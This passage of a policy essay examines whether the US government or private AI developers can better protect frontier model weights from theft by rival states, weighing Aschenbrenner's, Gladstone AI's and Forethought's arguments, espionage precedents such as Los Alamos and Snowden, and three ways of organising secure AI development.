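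Outsiders do not know how good at hacking a model must be to fall under the scheme either, because the NSA's tests are classified. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said in August that it wanted access to "all the models". ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that he did not name the companies involved or confirm that any of them had let the NSA see an unreleased model. An intelligence agency might also have privately warned a developer about a particular spy. The public evidence therefore probably understates, by an unknown amount, how much help developers have received.

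### Does the lack of help excuse developers?

Developers have used at least one kind of help. Five of the largest agreed to CAISI's tests, although these help the government understand dangerous models as much as they help the companies. Outsiders cannot tell whether developers followed the NSA's advice or received classified intelligence. The clearest security improvements in 2026 came when Anthropic moved its own engineers to security work and restricted access to its systems. These improvements show that a company could do more alone, but not how much it could have done with government help.

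At the top of RAND's scale, the lack of government help supports the explanation that protection is infeasible. None of the public measures lets a company check its staff against government records or have government hackers test its defences with secret techniques. A developer that had done everything else would still lack both in December 2026.

But this does not show that the government turned developers down, because most of them never publicly asked for such measures, and the administration adopted at least a weak form of several that Anthropic did request. In 2025 developers were more precise about electricity, exports and state laws than about security, and the Action Plan was also most precise about building data centres. The administration had its own reasons to want data centres, so this similarity does not prove that lobbying shaped the plan. Anthropic's reply to the plan is more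 informative, because the company objected at some length to chip sales but not to the missing security measures. In August 2026, soon after AI models broke into other companies' systems, Tucker reported that large technology companies were proposing ways to keep federal contracts coming.

Companies may have pressed the government for more help in private, where they can discuss their weaknesses safely. If so, they could publish a general list of what they requested, when they requested it and how the government answered, without telling an attacker much. Such a list would make it far easier to believe that the government is what holds them back.

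## Would a government-run project be more secure?

Companies lack several things that only a state can supply, and by the end of 2026 the US government had publicly supplied few of them. Some people argue that if a private firm cannot protect its models alone, the state should run AI development itself, as the US Army ran the atomic bomb project during the Second World War. That follows only if a state project could stop attackers whom a company cannot, and if the state cannot provide companies with what they lack.

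### Aschenbrenner's case for a state project

The best-known version of the argument is in "IV. The Project", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He presented this mainly as a forecast but also thought it was the only sane option.

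Aschenbrenner argued that once Chinese intelligence makes stealing American model weights its top priority, "it's probably impossible for a private company to get good enough security." In his view, the government would have to vet researchers strictly, monitor them constantly, limit their freedom to leave, make them work in shielded rooms and eventually protect the data centres too. He thought these needs were almost enough by themselves to justify a government project.

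A company could do some of this alone, since it can require staff to accept monitoring and work in a shielded room. The state would add secret intelligence, legal powers over staff and a defence against military attack. Aschenbrenner expected something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud companies, and did not insist that the state own the laboratories. He pointed out that private firms are allowed to make parts of American nuclear weapons but not to possess a finished one, so his plan would give private firms a larger role than the country allows them with its other weapons of mass destruction.

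Most of his other reasons have little to do with theft. He thought that no chief executive should have sole command of what might become the most powerful weapon in the world, and that elected governments have older and better-tested checks on power. He also thought that competing companies might all refuse to slow down, whereas a merged project could give up part of its lead for safety. This reason does bear on the cost explanation. A merger would end the race between American companies, but the project would still be racing China, so its managers would face a similar choice between speed and security.

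Aschenbrenner was not confident that the government would do the job well. He recalled that officials took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for early atomic research, and that an American committee then ignored a British report on the bomb for months.

### What Gladstone AI heard about the labs

The most detailed attempt to plan such a project came ten months later, in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Harris and Harris drew on a year of research by their consultancy, Gladstone AI. They interviewed more than 100 people, including staff at leading AI companies, former government hackers, intelligence officers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with former special forces soldiers and asked the soldiers how they would attack it.

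One of the soldiers thought he could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The data centre's head of security estimated that repairs would take between six months and a year. The building cost about $2 billion, and protecting it against this attack would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Harris and Harris withheld the method, so readers cannot check the soldier's estimate, but the head of security took the consequences seriously.

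A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws in the company's systems. One could have given users access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out without detection. He said that managers and security staff knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months, and he did not know whether anyone had fixed them since. If his account is accurate, the company could have fixed both flaws without government help.

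Harris and Harris go much further, concluding that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They rely on the judgement of a former defence official, statements by company insiders and known cases of Chinese espionage elsewhere in the technology industry, but do not identify a particular theft of frontier weights. Most of their interviewees are unnamed, some were whistleblowers with complaints about their employers, and the public version is heavily redacted. The specific accounts of flaws therefore deserve more weight than the general conclusion, although people who study espionage professionally may have good reasons for that conclusion that they cannot publish.

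The interviews also produced two theories about why the companies had not done more. Harris and Harris think most executives underestimate how effective state espionage is. Another former OpenAI researcher guessed instead that the company's leaders knew the danger but expected little punishment for bad security and feared that improving it would lose them the race. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. His guess fits the cost explanation, but Harris and Harris's theory doesn't fit any of the three explanations very well.

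One expert told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment", and that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres. Several teams studying the question had tentatively concluded that existing ones could not be converted. A former Israeli intelligence hacker thought that even people who understood RAND's requirements underestimated how hard SL5 would be to reach. Another specialist said the government could do it, but knew of no ultra-secure project of that size that had needed so much special equipment so quickly.

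Even so, most of the energy, defence and security specialists Harris and Harris asked, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run an AI project well from day to day. They thought it would move too slowly and could not hire or spend fast enough. Harris and Harris therefore recommend a partnership in which companies develop the AI and a government department, probably the Department of Energy, supervises the project broadly and closely monitors security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

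### Would a single project be easier to defend?

Some supporters of a state project want to merge the leading companies into it, which would leave fewer networks, less software and perhaps fewer models to defend. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that, other things being equal, one project would be harder to steal from, partly because it would have more money and closer access to the government's security experts.

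But a rival state would have a stronger reason to attack a national project, and might attack sooner, before the defences were ready. The project could also end up with more buildings and employees to protect than the separate companies would have had. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, called its paper a rough research note and reached no firm view on whether a merger would make theft less likely.

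An example shows why the answer is uncertain. Suppose three companies have similar models, and each independently has a 10% chance of losing its weights to a top state in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them is 27% (1 − 0.9³). One merged project with a 10% risk would be much safer, but if the attacker concentrated its efforts on that project and raised the risk to 27%, the advantage would disappear.

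Suppose the government leaves the companies separate but helps each reduce its risk of theft to 4%. The chance of at least one theft is then 11.5% (1 − 0.96³), almost as low as for the merged project before the attacker tried harder. If one company refuses to cooperate and stays at 10%, the total is 17%. The thief may need only one company's model, so security rules have to bind every company. The percentages are invented, but they show that the number of projects matters less than how well each one is protected and how hard the attacker tries.

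Forethought also suggests that a better-defended project might keep out weaker states and criminals but do less to stop China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal models. Merging projects could therefore limit the spread of dangerous models without protecting the American lead. Forethought tentatively concluded that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, chiefly because so few people would control it, which would remain a problem even if its security were excellent.

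### Would a state project provoke an attack?

Nobody Harris and Harris consulted thought the United States could hide a superintelligence project, because its data centre would use so much energy. Splitting the work between several sites would make the project less conspicuous, but intelligence specialists considered the links between the sites too vulnerable.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang discuss a proposal for the government to gather chips and researchers in a desert compound to gain lasting dominance. Their main objection is that the project would be visible. China could watch the compound by satellite, and would see a threat to its survival whether the project succeeded or lost control of its AI. They expect China to try to disable the project, first through spying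 and covert sabotage by hackers and by well-placed or blackmailed insiders, and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing the data centres.

Building underground would not solve the security problem. By one estimate, an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and an enemy could sabotage the site during construction.

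This is a good argument against announcing a bid for dominance, but a weaker one against state involvement in security. China would presumably also feel threatened by a private American company close to superintelligence. Harris and Harris expect that such a company would eventually provoke retaliation too, and would have less protection when it came. A national project might still provoke retaliation sooner, because its purpose would be harder to deny.

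Harris and Harris connect sabotage to theft. If an enemy wrecks the secure data centre, the developer has to stop work or move it to a less secure one, where the weights are easier to steal. A developer that was not racing anyone could wait and keep a copy of the weights in secure storage, which is much easier to provide than a secure place to use them.

Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a world in which the great powers can spy on and sabotage one another's AI projects. They think this mutual vulnerability discourages any of them from trying to dominate the others, and they compare it to nuclear deterrence. But they want governments to keep model weights away from terrorists and small hostile states. Someone who shares their view could believe AI is extremely dangerous and still not want one country to have an AI project that its main rivals cannot penetrate.

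### Who would work there?

According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked their backgrounds. The standard government check today can take months or years. Nearly half of the world's leading AI researchers are originally from China, by one measure based on where they took their first degree, and investigators may be unable to complete checks on many of them.

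A senior researcher at one American AI company told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and a fairly high proportion were Chinese citizens. Chinese intelligence can pressure Chinese citizens, and some American citizens, through relatives in China. A project that excluded foreigners would therefore lose much of its talent without removing the danger.

Harris and Harris propose a faster way to vet people, using private investigators and public information that the official process often misses, with the government certifying the results. They also suggest expanding an existing arrangement that lets American national laboratories hire foreigners for limited work. A state project, a contractor or a private company could use either method if the government recognised the result.

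A remote site might deter people. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would "go work at a startup". Harris and Harris expect that many engineers would go anyway because they see their work as a calling. Both predictions are guesses. Merging all the leading companies would leave researchers with fewer alternatives, but they could still move abroad or change careers unless a law restricted their freedom to do so.

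Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, thinks people exaggerate how many staff the strictest rules would affect. He told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights of its best model, so SL5 rules would apply only to small groups. Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical employees, half of them foreign citizens, and 100 have to work directly with the weights. If every employee needed American citizenship, the developer would lose 500 people. If only those 100 needed it, the developer could choose them from its 500 citizens and keep everyone else in other jobs. A few foreign employees might be irreplaceable in work on the weights, but the developer would still lose far less than a project that applied the same restrictions to everyone.

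This works for weights but much less well for techniques, because many researchers need to know them. Harris and Harris report that researchers commonly believe a ten-minute conversation could convey a method that makes training ten times more efficient. To keep such methods secret, a government or private project would have to vet and separate far more people.

### The state's own record

The argument for state control assumes that governments are better at keeping secrets. They clearly have one advantage, decades of experience defending themselves against other states, but their record also includes some very serious failures.

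The closest precedent is Soviet espionage at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb. Families there lived behind fences, officials monitored their communications, and people could discuss their work only with close colleagues. At least three people still gave secrets to the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass. Fuchs, a German-born communist, came with a British team, and the Americans relied on British vetting. Hall and Greenglass were born in New York. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the plutonium bomb that Fuchs had described.

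Aschenbrenner points out that even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project. Soviet intelligence did, however, so the secrecy failed against the most dangerous spies. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, also insisted that scientists discuss problems across its divisions, because strict separation would have slowed the work. A government project in a race therefore made the same kind of compromise between speed and secrecy that AI companies make now.

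The bomb secrets were more like training techniques than model weights. Fuchs could carry the important ideas in his head, and the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium and build the weapon. The case is therefore strong evidence that a state can fail to protect techniques, but weaker evidence about whether hardware that limits outgoing data could protect weights.

The National Security Agency's losses in 2013 are closer to the theft of a file. Edward Snowden, who worked for a private contractor at the agency's site in Hawaii, copied a very large number of secret documents and gave many of them to journalists. He had a security clearance and wide access to the agency's networks, so he did not have to break in. Afterwards the agency began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, told AI Frontiers that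 the agency had to recognise "that trusted insiders could pose real threats."

A developer can adopt that rule without becoming part of the government, and Anthropic had done so for access to its weights by May 2025. Snowden's case also shows that a clearance does not guarantee loyalty. But strict limits on copying would hinder someone stealing weights more than someone like Snowden, because a thief needs nearly all of a weight file, while a handful of leaked documents could do great damage.

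Government vetting has also created security risks. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had stolen the records of 21.5 million people. American officials linked the hackers to China. Most of the victims had applied for background checks, and their files contained details of debts, relatives and foreign contacts that a spy could exploit. If the government collected similar files on every AI researcher, it would have to protect them better than it protected the stolen records.

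These cases are famous because the secrecy failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often secrecy succeeds. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for about seven years before admitting in 1988 that it existed. Lockheed, a private company, had designed and built it under government security rules. Outsiders cannot be sure how much the Soviet Union knew, and a small fleet at a remote base is easier to hide than a data centre that needs as much power as a city. Still, the example shows that a private firm can do secret work of great military importance.

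None of the projects that leaked had the defences RAND listed for SL5 in 2024, so their failures do not prove that SL5 is impossible. They do show that a government-run project would still need those defences.

### Three ways to organise the work

A government could own the project outright, employ the researchers and hold the models. It could leave development to companies but treat them like defence contractors, requiring security clearances for their staff, inspecting their buildings and stopping work that breaks its rules. Or it could let companies make their own security decisions and offer intelligence, staff vetting and security tests to those that want them.

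| | State ownership | Contractors under state security rules | Private labs with state support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Full government checks, probably for most staff | Government checks for people near the weights and key techniques | Government checks only where the company asks and the law allows |
| Speed of work | Slowest at first, because of mergers, public hiring and budgets | Slower than now, with delays for approvals and inspections | Fastest, but companies can skip inconvenient measures |
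| Foreign staff | Heaviest losses, unless the government grants many exceptions | Losses mostly in the restricted groups | Fewest losses |
| Accountability | To elected leaders, though secrecy may keep out Congress and the public | Companies answer to inspectors, who answer to the government | Mainly to owners and customers, with little outside checking |
| Time to build | About as long as any new secure site, plus the time to set up the project | Two years or more for new sites, less for rules at existing ones | Similar for new sites, if companies choose to build them |

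The boundaries between these designs are less clear in practice. For example, the University of California ran Los Alamos under an army contract, so even the Manhattan Project was not run entirely by the government.

Government ownership would do little to shorten the construction of a secure site. Harris and Harris report that much of the electrical equipment for data centres comes from China, and that one Taiwanese firm makes 70% of the small chips that monitor and control servers. A government project that bought the same parts would have the same weaknesses. Replacing the suppliers or redesigning AI chips would take years. If the government started a project in January 2027 and needed two years to build a secure site, it would finish in 2029, about when the SL5 Task Force hopes private developers will be ready.

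Governments can speed up some of this work without owning the facilities. Harris and Harris were told that new gas power plants normally take five to seven years but could be ready in a little over two if officials removed permitting and supply delays. In its response to the White House, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed that the government use its emergency lending powers to help data-centre builders get permits faster, and require better security in return (IFP, 2025). Companies that want electricity sooner would then have a commercial reason to accept the security requirements.

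Cost is another obstacle to government ownership. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, which Harris and Harris equate to almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary spending. They doubt that the government could fund a whole project of that size, and suggest that investors keep funding AI development and receive profits from models that are safe to sell, while the government pays for security, control and oversight. Investors would then still want a model on the market, so a state project would have the same difficulty as a company in protecting a model that the public uses over the internet.

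The designs differ most in accountability. Aschenbrenner is right that a chief executive should not have unchecked control over a weapon, and voluntary state support does little to prevent that. But a government that runs the project also has to judge its own security, and can classify the evidence when that security fails. The United States had this problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Under the contractor design, the people who build the AI and those who inspect its security would at least work for different organisations.

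Voluntary support has the opposite weakness. A company afraid of falling behind can accept free intelligence and decline the inspections, and a thief can then target that company. Voluntary support is the easiest design to start, but it leaves the cost explanation's main problem unsolved. The contractor design seems the best of the three for security, provided that the rules cover every frontier developer, not just those that choose to sell to the government. The rules would also need to apply mainly to the most dangerous models, because a company that had to treat every research project as secret would lose many of the advantages that make it worth keeping private.

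### Does needing help mean accepting control?

A government does not need to own an AI company to give it the security help that only a state can provide. Intelligence officers can warn a private firm about a spy, and they already work with defence contractors. Investigators can vet people who do not work for the government. Government hackers can test a private network with its owner's consent.

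Harris and Harris add that disrupting foreign spies and their employers before they attack is harder to separate from the state. The intelligence and military specialists they spoke to insisted that defence alone will fail without this. A private company cannot lawfully do it, but American agencies can pursue spies who target a private company just as they pursue those who target a government laboratory, as long as the company and the agencies share information. Harris and Harris found that they often do not. One former researcher said that companies were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to officials.

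A company that needs the government's help will have to accept some government control. The government will not share classified warnings without deciding who may read them, and if it has to vouch for the people who work near the weights, it will want a say in who they are. If its testers find a serious flaw, it will want the power to require a fix. The government could have these security powers without choosing which models a company trains or taking its profits.

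Some people may still want a state project because they think superintelligence is a weapon no private person should command, or that only a merger can end the race between American companies. Those arguments would carry some weight even if every company reached SL5, and people who find them convincing should weigh them against Forethought's worry about concentrated power. A state might also have to take over if companies refused to follow security rules or repeatedly failed to. But nobody has yet shown that government ownership would protect against theft better than strict government rules would. A developer that cannot reach SL5 alone therefore has good reason to ask for binding rules and inspection rather than wait for the government to take charge.
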